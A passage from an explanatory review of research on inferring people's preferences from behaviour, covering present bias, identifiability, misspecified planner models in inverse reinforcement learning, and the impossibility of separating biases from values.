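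The two figures also measure different things, since 54% is the share of participants who named the café and 0.59 is the probability the procedure gave it. If all 50 participants had been 59% confident in the café and named the answer they thought likelier, all of them would have named it. The closeness of the two figures is therefore not evidence that the procedure and the participants reasoned alike.

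Even if the procedure agreed perfectly with the human judges, both could be making the same mistake. Evans and colleagues named finding an alternative to human judgments as one of two priorities for further work, and planted utilities are one such alternative.

### What choices reveal about present bias

Economists have studied how much of an agent's planted utilities and biases a procedure could recover with unlimited data. They usually replace the hyperbola with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies every future utility by a present-bias factor β and again by a factor δ for each period of delay. An agent with β = 1 is time-consistent. With β = 0.8 and δ = 1, 110 dollars tomorrow is worth 88, less than 100 dollars now. When both payments are a month away, the larger is still worth 88 but the smaller is worth only 80, so the preference reverses as before.

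The central question is whether preferences are identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer. Choices alone are not enough to identify them. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) extends an older result about consistent agents to Sophisticated ones. If the observer knows the exact probability of every choice in every state and sets the utility of one reference action to zero, then for any β and δ, exactly one utility function reproduces all the choices.

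The proof works backwards from the last period, which has no future to discount, so the choice probabilities there give the utilities directly. One period earlier, the log odds of an action equal its immediate utility plus βδ times the future gain it brings. The observer can pick any βδ, subtract the discounted future gain, and treat the remainder as the immediate utility.

For example, suppose someone goes to the gym half the time, so the log odds of going are 0, and each visit brings a future gain of 4. The visit itself must have a utility of −3.6 if βδ is 0.9, or −1.6 if βδ is 0.4. The first person hates the gym, and the second mildly dislikes it but neglects the future, yet they behave identically. Without any discounting, a visit is worth 0.4 to the first and 2.4 to the second, so an assistant deciding whether to encourage someone to go would need to know which kind of person they were.

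One solution is an exclusion restriction, an assumption that something affects the future value of an action but not its immediate utility. Suppose a doctor's letter raises the future gain from a gym visit from 4 to 6 without changing how pleasant the visit is. If the log odds of going rise from 0 to 0.8, then βδ must be 0.8/2 = 0.4, and the immediate utility of the visit is −1.6. Abbring and colleagues propose a version for shopping, where the price of a rival brand may affect a household's plans but not how much it enjoys the brand it buys.

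This gives only the product of β and δ. Separating them takes at least three periods, because β applies once to the whole future while δ applies again with each period. Abbring and colleagues prove that two suitable restrictions normally leave a finite number of possible values for the pair (β, δ).

Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, showed that an earlier claim about such restrictions has no content. Fang and Wang (2015), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, had estimated present bias and naivety from women's decisions about mammograms, and claimed that restrictions of this kind identify their model for almost all data sets. Their proof relied on having more equations than unknowns, but that isn't always enough. For example, three equations that all give the sum of the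 same two numbers don't determine either number. The theorem used in the proof applies to almost all conceivable data sets, but the exceptions include the data sets that the model can generate. The proof therefore doesn't show that the model is identifiable, though it may be, as Abbring and colleagues acknowledge.

Even when a unique answer exists, finding it can take an impractical amount of data. Abbring and colleagues set the discount factors to β = 0.80 and δ = 0.50 in a three-period model with six states, and recovered both from the exact choice probabilities. They then simulated 100 data sets, drawing choices for a million agents. The estimates of β and δ varied widely, although their product stayed fairly close to the true value of 0.40. With the true discount factors, an agent gives the next period a weight of 0.40 and the one after it 0.20. A time-consistent agent with δ = 0.40 uses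 weights of 0.40 and 0.16, so the two agents are hard to distinguish by their choices. The utility estimates are also imprecise, because each pair of discount factors implies a different utility function.

*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2021) gives a more favourable result for Sophisticated agents with a finite horizon. Changes in their choice probabilities over time can uniquely determine both discount factors and the utilities. Tsubota reports that the estimator performed well in simulation.

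### Procrastination or waiting for a better day

Recovering preferences is also difficult because the observer usually has to assume how the agent's circumstances vary from day to day. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) studies someone who has to complete a task, such as paying a parking fine, before a deadline. How inconvenient the task is varies at random, so the person may delay because of present bias or because tomorrow might be more convenient.

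A two-day example shows the problem. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, with an average of 1, and anyone who waits must pay tomorrow. A person with β = 0.8 and δ = 1 pays today if the cost is below 0.8, which happens 40% of the time. A time-consistent person whose cost is 0.25 on 40% of days and 1.5 on the rest faces the same average cost and also pays today 40% of the time.

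Heidhues and Strack prove that the problem is general. If costs come from the same distribution each day, the chance that someone completes an unfinished task never falls as the deadline approaches. But with a suitable cost distribution, any such pattern is compatible with any degree of present bias, whether the person is Sophisticated or fully Naive. Any estimate of β from such data therefore depends on the distribution the observer assumes.

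They also show how large the error can be, in what amounts to a planted test. The simulated agent was time-consistent (β = 1) and had five days to complete a task whose payoffs were uniformly distributed. The observer knew the exact probability of completion on each day, δ, and the mean and standard deviation of the payoffs. Only the shape of the payoff distribution was unknown. The table shows the best-fitting β under each assumed shape.

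| Assumed shape | β if the observer assumes a Sophisticated agent | β if the observer assumes a Naive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Laplace | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Extreme value | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The logistic row is especially relevant because logistic noise produces softmax choice between two options, which is a standard assumption. An observer who made this assumption would infer a substantial bias in an agent that had none. The observer would see little sign of the error in the fit, because most of the wrong noise shapes reproduced the completion probabilities closely. More data may not help. In a variant with a Naive agent whose planted β was 0.9, the estimates eventually moved further from the truth as the number of days increased.

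### Data that narrow the answer

Some other kinds of data can separate bias from preference. Heidhues and Strack consider asking people what they would pay to keep the option of doing the task later. As the deadline approaches, this option loses value faster for someone waiting for an easier day than for someone who is simply impatient. In their example with a uniform distribution, five days of such answers were consistent with any β from 0.82 to 1.28, even if the observer knew that δ was 1. Twenty days gave a tight estimate only if the observer knew δ. Otherwise, a β of 0.84 remained possible.

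Another approach is to ask people what they believe. Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2025), in *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, studied purchases of insecticide-treated bed nets in a malarial region of rural Odisha, India. They asked households what they expected to happen, assuming that these expectations affect a net's later value but not the immediate utility of buying it. They also asked questions designed to reveal time preferences, and used the answers as imperfect signals of whether a household was time-consistent, Naive or Sophisticated.

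Mahajan and colleagues prove that both kinds of answer, together with three periods of choices, are enough to determine the share of each type and the preferences of the consistent and Sophisticated households. Without further assumptions, the data only bound the discount factors of Naive households. Mahajan and colleagues estimated that about a third of households were consistent, half were Naive and a sixth were Sophisticated. The estimated β was 0.16 for Sophisticated households and 0.06 for Naive ones. These values imply an extremely strong bias toward the present.

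A specification that reads brains might get beliefs from the causal model instead of a survey. This would supply part of the missing information, if the specification interpreted the beliefs correctly.

Choices to limit one's own options are a third source of evidence. A consistent agent has no reason to go out of its way to have fewer options, so Beth's detour suggests inconsistency in a way that Alice's donut does not. Abbring and colleagues suggest basing identification on such choices. But these choices don't reliably show an agent's type. Mahajan and colleagues offered a contract that bundled a net with two later re-treatments, intended to appeal to Sophisticated households, and found that Naive households bought it more often. Agents that show no interest in commitment may still be inconsistent. In Heidhues and Strack's model, even a Sophisticated person with strong present bias never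 wants an earlier deadline, because it would leave fewer chances of a day when the task is easy.

The 0.59 in the donut example depends on the assumptions that a donut has the same utility on every walk and by every route, that noise follows softmax, and that discounting follows one particular curve. The first assumption works like an exclusion restriction, since distance changes while the utility of the food does not. Without that assumption, the same record could come from an unbiased agent that craved donuts on two days and vegetables on the third.

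### Agents that are still learning

The agents discussed so far have had fixed preferences, whether or not they acted on them well. But a person may still be learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several genres of film before discovering that thrillers are their favourite. An observer who assumed that every choice reflected settled tastes would count the early experiments as evidence of preference.

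Abdel Sadek and colleagues model a learner that acts repeatedly and receives a reward after each action. A predictor sees the actions but not the rewards, and estimates the reward function at every step. They consider two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner may choose actions in any way, as long as its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero. A softmax learner chooses actions by applying softmax to its current estimates of the rewards, which approach the true values over time.

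They score the predictor in three ways, and ask whether its average error must also shrink towards zero as the record grows.

| What the score measures | No-regret learner | Softmax learner |
|---|---|---|
| Reward lost by acting on the estimate | Guaranteed | Open |
| Difference between the softmax policies that the estimated and true rewards imply | Impossible to guarantee | Open |
| Largest error in any single reward | Impossible to guarantee | Guaranteed |

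The guarantee for no-regret learners has a simple proof. At each step, the predictor assigns a reward of 1 to the learner's last action and 0 to all others. Acting on this estimate copies the learner one step late, so with rewards between 0 and 1, the predictor loses at most 1 more in total than the learner does. When the state changes from step to step, the predictor copies the learner's last action in the same state, and the extra loss is at most the number of states. The predictor therefore meets the guarantee without learning how much the learner values anything.

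Observing a no-regret learner may reveal little beyond which action it prefers, because it may find the best action at once and never try another. A viewer who watches only thrillers may hate comedies or like them just as much, and seeing them choose more thrillers won't show which. If the cinema ran out of thrillers, an assistant would need to know whether the viewer likes comedies.

A softmax learner reveals more because it keeps choosing every option occasionally. The predictor can estimate utilities by inverting the softmax formula on the share of choices that went to each action, as in the earlier two-option example. Suppose again that A has utility 1, B has utility 0 and α is 2, but that the learner at first thinks they are equal. It chooses evenly for 20 rounds and then learns the true values. After 100 rounds, the expected share of A is about 80%, which gives an estimated utility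 difference of 0.71 instead of 1. After 1,000 rounds, the share is 87% and the estimate is 0.96, because the first 20 rounds are a smaller fraction of the total.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound on this kind of error for any number of actions and for problems with many states. If the learner's own total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, the predictor's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error still goes to zero. The predictor must know α. The bound applies only after the learner has tried every action, which could take a long time when there are many, and it is loose when some actions are rare.

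The paper is theoretical and includes no simulations, so it does not show how well the method works on records of realistic length. A planted test would be straightforward, since the experimenter could choose both the rewards and how fast the agent learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their softmax learner is not a realistic model of human limitations, because it must eventually estimate every reward perfectly.

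Both kinds of learner are supposed to improve with experience, but Alice might not. If she stays Naive, she will set out for the café and end up eating donuts every day. A predictor that copied her last action would rank donuts as her top preference every time.

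## What happens when the agent's bias is not the one the method assumes?

Misspecification is a mismatch between the planner a method assumes and the planner the agent has. An observer would make this mistake by treating Alice as a consistent agent or by assuming the wrong noise parameter. Some mismatches do little harm, but others reverse the inferred preference.

### A short-sighted agent

Suppose an agent in a corridor can take only one of two prizes. The prize three steps to its left is worth 1, and the prize ten steps to its right is worth 4. The agent plans four steps ahead, so it never considers the larger prize. It walks to the best prize within range, or tosses a coin if everything within range is worthless. It goes left on all five separate trips.

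The observer assumes softmax choice with α = 2 and an agent that considers both prizes. Each prize could be worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the observer starts by treating all 25 combinations as equally likely. A softmax agent with the planted utilities would go left only about once in 400 trips, so five trips to the left practically rule out the correct answer. The observer ends up 98% sure that the agent prefers the left prize. An assistant acting on this conclusion would fetch the smaller prize, for a regret of 3.

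The observer's log loss is 32.1 (lower is better), far worse than the 3.2 it would have scored by ignoring the trips. An observer who knew how far ahead the agent plans would score 3.0, a slight improvement on 3.2, because the trips show only that the left prize is probably worth something.

Chan and colleagues give a milder example on a five-by-five grid of ice, where falling into a hole carries a penalty of 10 and one move in five goes in an unintended direction. Their agent also heads for a small prize nearby because it plans no more than four steps ahead. A softmax agent would take the same path only if the near prize were worth "not much less" than the far one. An observer that assumes a softmax agent therefore overrates the near prize, but may not rank it first.

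### Eight biases in three environments

Chan and colleagues built their simulated agents by altering the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state for an agent that plans perfectly:

V(*s*) = max over *a* of Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × [*U*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γV(*s*′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states *s*′, and γ is the discount factor for each step. Changing one part of the equation at a time produces eight biases, counting softmax noise as one.

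| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| max | Use a softmax average instead | Noisy choice |
| P | Sharpen or flatten the probabilities | Over- or underestimating one's control |
| P | Tilt them towards good or bad outcomes | Optimism or pessimism |
| *U* | Pass gains and losses through a curve | Loss aversion |
| *U* + γV | Weigh the best moment, not the total | Neglect of duration |
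| γ | Lower it, stop after *h* steps, or discount hyperbolically | Three forms of short-sightedness |

The main test used 20 randomly generated worlds, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states had rewards, each with four possible values, so there were 64 candidate utility functions. An observer watched 3, 15 or 30 steps and updated its probabilities exactly by Bayes' rule, so approximation error could not affect the results.

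When the observer knew the agent's bias, the bias often made the planted utilities easier to infer. Seven of the eight biases, all except loss aversion, had at least one strength at which 30 steps revealed more about those utilities than 30 steps of perfectly rational behaviour. This comparison favours the biases because it uses the best strength of each, and many other strengths made inference harder. Results on the icy grid were similar.

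This happens because a rational agent may behave identically under many different utility functions. It always picks A over B, whether A is better by 0.1 or by 10. A softmax agent picks A more often when the gap is larger, so its choices show the size of the gap, as in the earlier two-option example. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems with one state and two actions, a rational agent's full policy gives no information about which candidate is correct, while a softmax agent's full policy identifies it exactly.

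The third environment was a driving simulator with four possible utility functions, where an observer that learned nothing would score a log loss of 1.386. When the simulated driver planned seven steps ahead, it merged between two cars in much the same way under all four functions, and the observer scored 1.383. When it planned three steps ahead, it left the road to overtake if its utility function gave enough weight to speed. The observer's score improved to 0.690, about what it would get by narrowing four candidates to two.

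Chan and colleagues then had the observer assume softmax choice with α = 10, whatever the agent's actual bias. In both the random worlds and the driving simulator, this did far more damage than the biases had done when the observer modelled them correctly, and it could be worse than making no inference at all. The observer often did much better than this when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, or when it confused two forms of short-sightedness, such as steep discounting and a fixed planning horizon.

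These successes are encouraging for researchers who can make a reasonable guess at a person's biases, but in each one the observer's equation came from the same short list used to generate the agents.

### How far a small error can spread

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct utilities. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one. It measures the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probability the agent gives its chosen action and the probability the model gives that action. The divergence is 0 for a perfect model.

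For the discouraging result, suppose an agent picks a number *a* between 0 and 1, and its utility is *a*^θ × (1 − *a*)^(1 − θ). It prefers low numbers if θ is near 0 and high numbers if θ is near 1. The observer assumes the agent chooses by softmax. It does, except that when θ is below 0.001 it gives a billion times the normal weight to a very thin strip of numbers at the top of the range. If the observer sees a single choice from this strip, it infers that θ is close to 1 when θ is actually close to 0, which is almost the largest error possible.

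The model can still be almost perfect, because the strip can be as thin as we like. If the strip is 10⁻¹² wide, the agent picks from it about six times in 10,000, and the divergence is only about 0.01. Hong and colleagues prove that a similar agent exists for any record of behaviour, any assumed model and any problem with a continuous range of actions. For such an agent, the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible.

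They consider such cases unlikely in practice, since the agent's quirk has to coincide exactly with the actions the observer happens to see. In the example, the observer would avoid the error in nearly all records, because the agent seldom picks from the strip.

The encouraging result needs two assumptions. One is that a single utility function fits the data best. The other is strong log-concavity, which means roughly that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the utility parameters, curves downwards by at least some amount *c*. Then

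expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/*c*) × divergence.

Log-concavity rules out an action that becomes less likely as a parameter rises and then more likely again. For example, people who prefer chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla if the chocolate gets better. But Hong and colleagues found that the assumption can fail even for a nearly optimal agent on a three-by-three grid, where moving up is the best choice when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

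Hong and colleagues bound the divergence for an observer with the wrong discount factor, but this bound can also be too loose to be useful. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it is 2 × 5 × 3 × 0.01/(0.02 × 0.03) = 500. In their grid experiments, the unknown parameter lay between 1 and 4, so the squared error could not exceed 9 even without the bound.

The experiments therefore provide better evidence than the bound. In three small grid worlds, the observer had to infer the value of a distant goal from agents that were short-sighted or underestimated the risk of slipping. In the game Lunar Lander, it had to infer the position of the landing pad from simulated pilots that misjudged their engines or had not finished training. The experimenters had set the correct answer in every case. Small divergences went with small errors in the inferred parameter,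 and the errors did not jump suddenly as the divergences grew.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled play and used it as the agent. The observer's model began as a near-optimal pilot, and they mixed in more of the imitation at each stage. The inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate. However, each stage was bound to bring the model closer to the agent, because the imitation was the agent, whereas a researcher who adds a plausible bias to a model of a person can't be sure that the change makes the model more accurate.

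### Which mistakes the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which wrong assumptions about an agent a method can make and still be guaranteed to give a good answer, given unlimited data. Under their weaker standard, an answer is good if the inferred utilities have the same best policies as the true ones. Their stronger standard requires the inferred utilities to rank all policies in the same order as the true ones.

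They apply these standards to three common models. The third, maximum causal entropy, is close to softmax and describes an agent that maximises its utility plus a bonus for keeping its choices random.

| Model the observer assumes | Mistakes that preserve the best policies | Mistakes that preserve the whole order |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimisation | None | None |
| Softmax | Any, if the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Wrong α only |
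| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Wrong weight on randomness only |

An agent on the safe side of the line might pick its favourite of three options 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, regardless of how much it values them. An observer that assumes softmax with α = 1 would correctly identify the favourite, but would infer that the other two have equal utility, each 1.10 below it. The planted utilities could be 10, 9 and 0. If the favourite ran out, an assistant using the inferred utilities would have no basis for offering the option worth 9 over the one worth 0.

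The softmax guarantee doesn't cover the short-sighted agent in the corridor, because the action the agent takes most often is not its best one.

The theorem's tolerance for a wrong α covers only comparisons between policies whose utilities the observer inferred together, because changing the scale does not affect those comparisons. It does not cover the bad trade in the earlier two-option example, which involved something whose value the assistant already knew on a fixed scale.

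None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose entering a room has a planted utility of −1 and leaving it one step later has a utility of 0, so the agent usually stays out. The agent discounts by a factor of 0.94 per step, but the observer assumes 0.95. Under that assumption, utilities of 189 for entering and −200 for leaving fit the agent's behaviour as well as the planted utilities do, because 189 − 0.95 × 200 = −1. If an assistant adopted these utilities and planned with the agent's real discount factor, it would value entering at 189 − 0.94 × 200 = +1 and send the agent into the room.

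This is an example of potential shaping, which adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the utility of moving from state *s* to state *s*′, for any function Φ. The additions cancel out over time if the agent and the observer use the same discount factor γ. If the observer knew the factor was 0.94, many pairs of utilities would still fit, but all of them would make entering worth −1 overall. When the factors differ, a small remainder is left, and a large enough Φ can make it outweigh the agent's actual preferences. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for an observer that is wrong about how actions change the state of the world.

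Their first paper judged each answer only as right or wrong, so it left open the possibility that a small mistake would cause only a small error. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that this is not guaranteed in general. They measured the distance between two utility functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both put all policies in the same order. If the discount factor or the model of the world is wrong by any amount, the method cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which two utility functions have little in common.

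They also found that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with utility, including softmax, can guarantee a good answer after a small change in the observed policy. For example, a softmax agent with α = 2 chooses A 50.05% of the time if it prefers A by 0.001, and 49.95% of the time if it prefers B by 0.001, so a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the inferred preference.

These theorems seem to contradict the steady results of Hong and colleagues because the two papers measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared difference between parameters, which would be tiny for the two agents who barely care about A or B. Skalse and Abate object that this measure can be small for utility functions with opposite orders and large for ones with the same order. Their own distance ignores scale, so the reversal counts as a large error even if only 0.001 units of utility are at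 stake. Regret would be low in this case if the observer had the right α, but an agent that cared a lot and chose very noisily would produce the same record.

The papers also differ in which utility functions they allow. In the grid worlds of Hong and colleagues, the only unknown was the value of the goal, so a pair like 189 and −200 was never a candidate. Skalse and Abate accept that such a restriction could remove some of their negative results. In the room example, an observer that knew leaving was worth 0 would have inferred −1 for entering. However, the restriction has to be true of the agent, which is hard to check in a person, although researchers can easily arrange it in a simulation.

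Skalse and Abate's results are worst-case proofs, and the two papers include no tests on simulated agents. The papers don't show how often a method would make these errors. They also leave open whether hyperbolic discounting has the same problem as an ordinary discount factor.

### Options the agent never considered

An observer can also be wrong about what the agent was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that thinks the shopper also considered a cheaper packet with more peanuts will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

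Freedman and colleagues tested this kind of mistake on simulated agents whose utilities they had set. The agents crossed four 20-by-20 grids containing lava, and each chose the best path from its own list of options. An observer with a different list inferred how much the agent cared about lava and time. Regret was the amount this observer lost compared with one that had the correct list. They did 24 runs for each kind of mismatch.

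Median regret was 0 for every kind of mistake, so most did not change what the observer would do. When the agent's list included the best path, mean regret was also close to 0. When the best path was missing from the agent's list but the observer's list contained everything the agent had considered, the mean was 0.23. It rose to 2.06 when the observer's list also left out some of the agent's options, and the worst run had a regret of 24.7. The 2.06 mean is imprecise, with a standard error of about 1.3, because a few very bad runs account for much of it.

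In the worst cases, the observer infers the opposite of the planted utilities. Suppose an agent that dislikes both lava and long walks can choose only between two long paths through lava, and it takes the slightly better one. If the observer doesn't know about the other bad path and thinks shorter, safer ones were available, the agent appears to have picked the longest path with the most lava, so the observer concludes that it likes lava and long walks.

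Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the observer a list that is too long rather than too short. This makes a complete reversal less likely but doesn't prevent milder errors. The robot in the supermarket had such a list and still misunderstood the shopper.

### Better predictions, worse values

In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Steinhardt and Evans (2017) argue that when models are misspecified, keeping the one that predicts behaviour best can favour the wrong values. They imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly.

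A model with the correct goal can easily predict behavior less well if it is slightly wrong about something else. Suppose the model that assumes a love of boring work gives work a probability of 99% every day. Its log loss over the 100 days is 5.6. Another model has the correct goal but gives only a 90% probability to what the person does each day, because it allows for occasional days off. Its log loss is 10.5, so a researcher who selected models by their predictions would choose the wrong one. The mistake would become visible if someone offered the person a shortcut to the goal, since the better-scoring model predicts that the person would refuse it and keep working.

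One could object that a correct understanding of the goal should improve predictions of finer details, such as which tasks the person does first. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable but not certain. They point out that language models that treated text as a sequence of words had predicted the next word better than models built on the tree structure of grammar, although linguists considered the trees more accurate.

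Steinhardt and Evans also ran a small simulation of procrastination, in which someone has nine days to do a tedious task and finishes it on the last day. One model assumed softmax choice with an unknown amount of noise. After six days of delay, it assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less to this person than the effort. When the person finally did the task, the model attributed the whole record to noise, and its estimate returned almost to where it had started. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to the person not caring about the task. The simulation illustrates the problem but doesn't test whether either model can recover a planted utility, because Steinhardt and Evans made up the sequence of actions.

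Missing observations can have the same effect as a wrong planner. A website may record a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam, the pass mark or the internship that follows. The record shows the student's effort but not its purpose, so an observer may conclude that the student reads course notes for pleasure. More data of the same kind would not help, because the website never records the exam.

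The earlier example of the smoker who wishes to quit shows that accurate predictions may not reveal a person's values. Steinhardt and Evans argue that this holds even for predictions about hypothetical situations. In their example, Bob would keep smoking even if a completely effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that he values smoking predicts this correctly, but we might still reject it because of what we know about addiction.

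### Learning from imperfect demonstrators

Some recent methods try to depend less on an exact model of the agent's mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations from several demonstrators, none of whom performs the task perfectly. The user specifies an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible result, rather than specifying a bias. The method keeps every utility function under which all the demonstrators are within their limits, then selects one that separates them clearly from a poor baseline. Adding a demonstrator can only remove candidate utility functions.

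In the main test, agents had to reach a fixed goal on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that could serve as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal. The score measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the inferred utilities, so 0 is ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the score fell from 0.389 to 0.043. A maximum-entropy method barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. It tends to assign high utility to whatever demonstrators do often, and 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignored any given portal.

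Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five software tools. Each demonstrator could use only one tool correctly. They knew the perfect answer to every problem and checked how often the model scored it above an answer with at most one error. The new method did so 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, below the 50% it would have got by giving every answer the same score.

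Both tests had known correct answers, and the results are good. But the limits themselves can be misspecified. If a limit is too strict, the method may discard the correct utility function, and if it is too loose, many wrong ones survive. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and gradually tightening them when the right limits are unknown. An experimenter can calculate exactly how far a simulated demonstrator falls short, but doing this for a person would require already knowing the person's utilities.

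Observing an agent in different environments can also remove some of the ambiguity. In the room example, an observer could rule out a utility of −200 for leaving by watching what the agent does when it starts inside and can leave. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose the environment for each new demonstration. They tested the method with planted utilities on sets of 100 random mazes. One version did as well with 20 demonstrations as an observer that cycled through the mazes did with 100. This version often chose mazes with no route to any goal, because the agent's aimless wandering there showed that it valued all the other squares equally.

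The method assumes that the observer knows the agent's noise level. Villin and colleagues prove that their guarantees still hold if the assumed level is wrong, but with an extra error proportional to how far the agent falls short of optimal under the assumed model. In the maze tests, the simulated agent had exactly the assumed noise level, so the extra error was zero.

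## Can the bias and the values be inferred together?

An observer that assumes a planner may assume the wrong one. It could instead infer the planner and the utility function together from the agent's behaviour, as Evans and colleagues did with a short list of possible planners. But if the list includes every possible planner, no amount of behaviour can determine the agent's values, and the observer needs some other kind of assumption.

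### Any utility function fits any policy

In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) imagine an observer that knows an agent's whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations it never meets. Watching the agent for longer wouldn't help, because the observer can already predict every action. The observer only has to decompose the policy into a planner and a utility function that together produce it.

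However, every utility function belongs to some decomposition. For any policy π and any utility function *U*, we can define a planner *d* that returns π whatever utility function it receives. Then *d*(*U*) = π, so *U* fits the behaviour perfectly. Since *U* was arbitrary, its opposite fits just as well.

We can see this with the smoker who wants to quit, reduced to one state and two actions. Suppose the experimenter gives the agent a utility of 1 for abstaining and 0 for smoking, and a planner that adds 2 to smoking for the craving and then picks the action with the higher total, so the agent always smokes. The table shows four ways to decompose this policy into a planner and utilities, and what an assistant would do if it adopted the utilities in each.

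| Planner | Utility of smoking | Utility of abstaining | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the craving, then picks the higher total (planted) | 0 | 1 | Helps the agent quit |
| Picks the action with the highest utility | 1 | 0 | Supplies cigarettes |
| Picks the action with the lowest utility | −1 | 0 | Helps the agent quit |
| Ignores utility and always smokes | 0 | 0 | Has no reason to do anything |

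Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three decompositions degenerate. An observer can build them for any agent by copying the policy into the utility function or into the planner. The decomposition in which the agent picks the lowest utility leads to the right advice here only by luck, because it would also lead to taking cigarettes away from someone who smoked for pleasure and did not want to stop.

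More varied observations help with some other ambiguities. Rawat and Rust describe a proof that watching a rational agent in two sufficiently different environments reveals its utilities up to a constant. They describe another that watching experts with different planning horizons reveals both utilities and discount factors. Both proofs assume that the observer knows how utilities lead to choices. A planner that ignores utility can produce any behaviour in any environment, so observing the agent in new environments doesn't rule it out.

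Knowing the planner doesn't always solve the problem either. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the behaviour of hyperbolic discounters generally doesn't reveal enough about their utilities to identify the best policy. So an observer who correctly inferred the bias of an agent like Alice might still be unable to say what would be best for her.

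### How much an assistant could lose

Armstrong and Mindermann also prove a bound on regret. They limit the utility of each action in each state to between −1 and 1. Regret can be no larger than *G*, the largest gap that any such utility function allows between the best and worst totals an assistant could achieve.

Any policy the assistant follows has a total between the worst and the best, which differ by *G*. If the total is in the lower half of that range, the regret is at least *G*/2. If it is in the upper half, reversing the sign of every utility turns the best total into the worst and puts the assistant's total in the lower half, so its regret is again at least *G*/2. Both utility functions fit the agent's behaviour, so the observer can't rule out either one, and the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the maximum.

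For the smoker, one action is worth 1 and the other is worth −1, so the maximum regret is 2. An assistant that chose between them by tossing a coin would have an expected regret of at most 1, half the maximum. Without assumptions about the planner, the assistant can't guarantee a lower expected regret, however long it watches the smoker.

This result concerns the worst case and doesn't show that an assistant with sensible assumptions would usually do badly. It also isn't entirely new. In a review published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018), one reviewer pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the same bound in 2017, for systems that receive a corrupted version of their reward. The reviewer thought the paper's main contribution was its argument about simplicity.

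### Can simplicity pick out the right pair?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), the published version of the paper, claims that an observer can't separate an agent's bias from its values by choosing the simplest decomposition of its behavior. Scientists often face many hypotheses that fit the data equally well, and simplicity can help them choose. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any ten points, but if the points lie on a straight line, we choose the line.

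Simplicity again means low Kolmogorov complexity, or having a short program. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy takes a million bits. Running the planner on the utility function reproduces the policy, so no pair of planner and utility function can be much shorter than a million bits. A degenerate pair needs only the policy program and a few extra lines. For example, the utility function could return 1 for the action the policy takes and 0 for any other, and the planner could pick the action with the highest utility. If the extra lines take 100 bits, this pair is 0.01% longer than the policy program.

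Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible pair has to contain more information than a degenerate one. From any decomposition we can calculate how much immediate utility the agent gives up in each state by not taking the action with the highest utility. In the degenerate pairs this amount is the same in every state. It is 0 for the agent that picks the highest utility and for the agent with no preferences, and 1 for the agent that picks the lowest. In a sensible pair it varies a great deal, because people make different mistakes in different situations and give things up now for later gains. If this pattern is hard to describe even for someone who knows the whole policy, the sensible pair must be longer than the degenerate ones.

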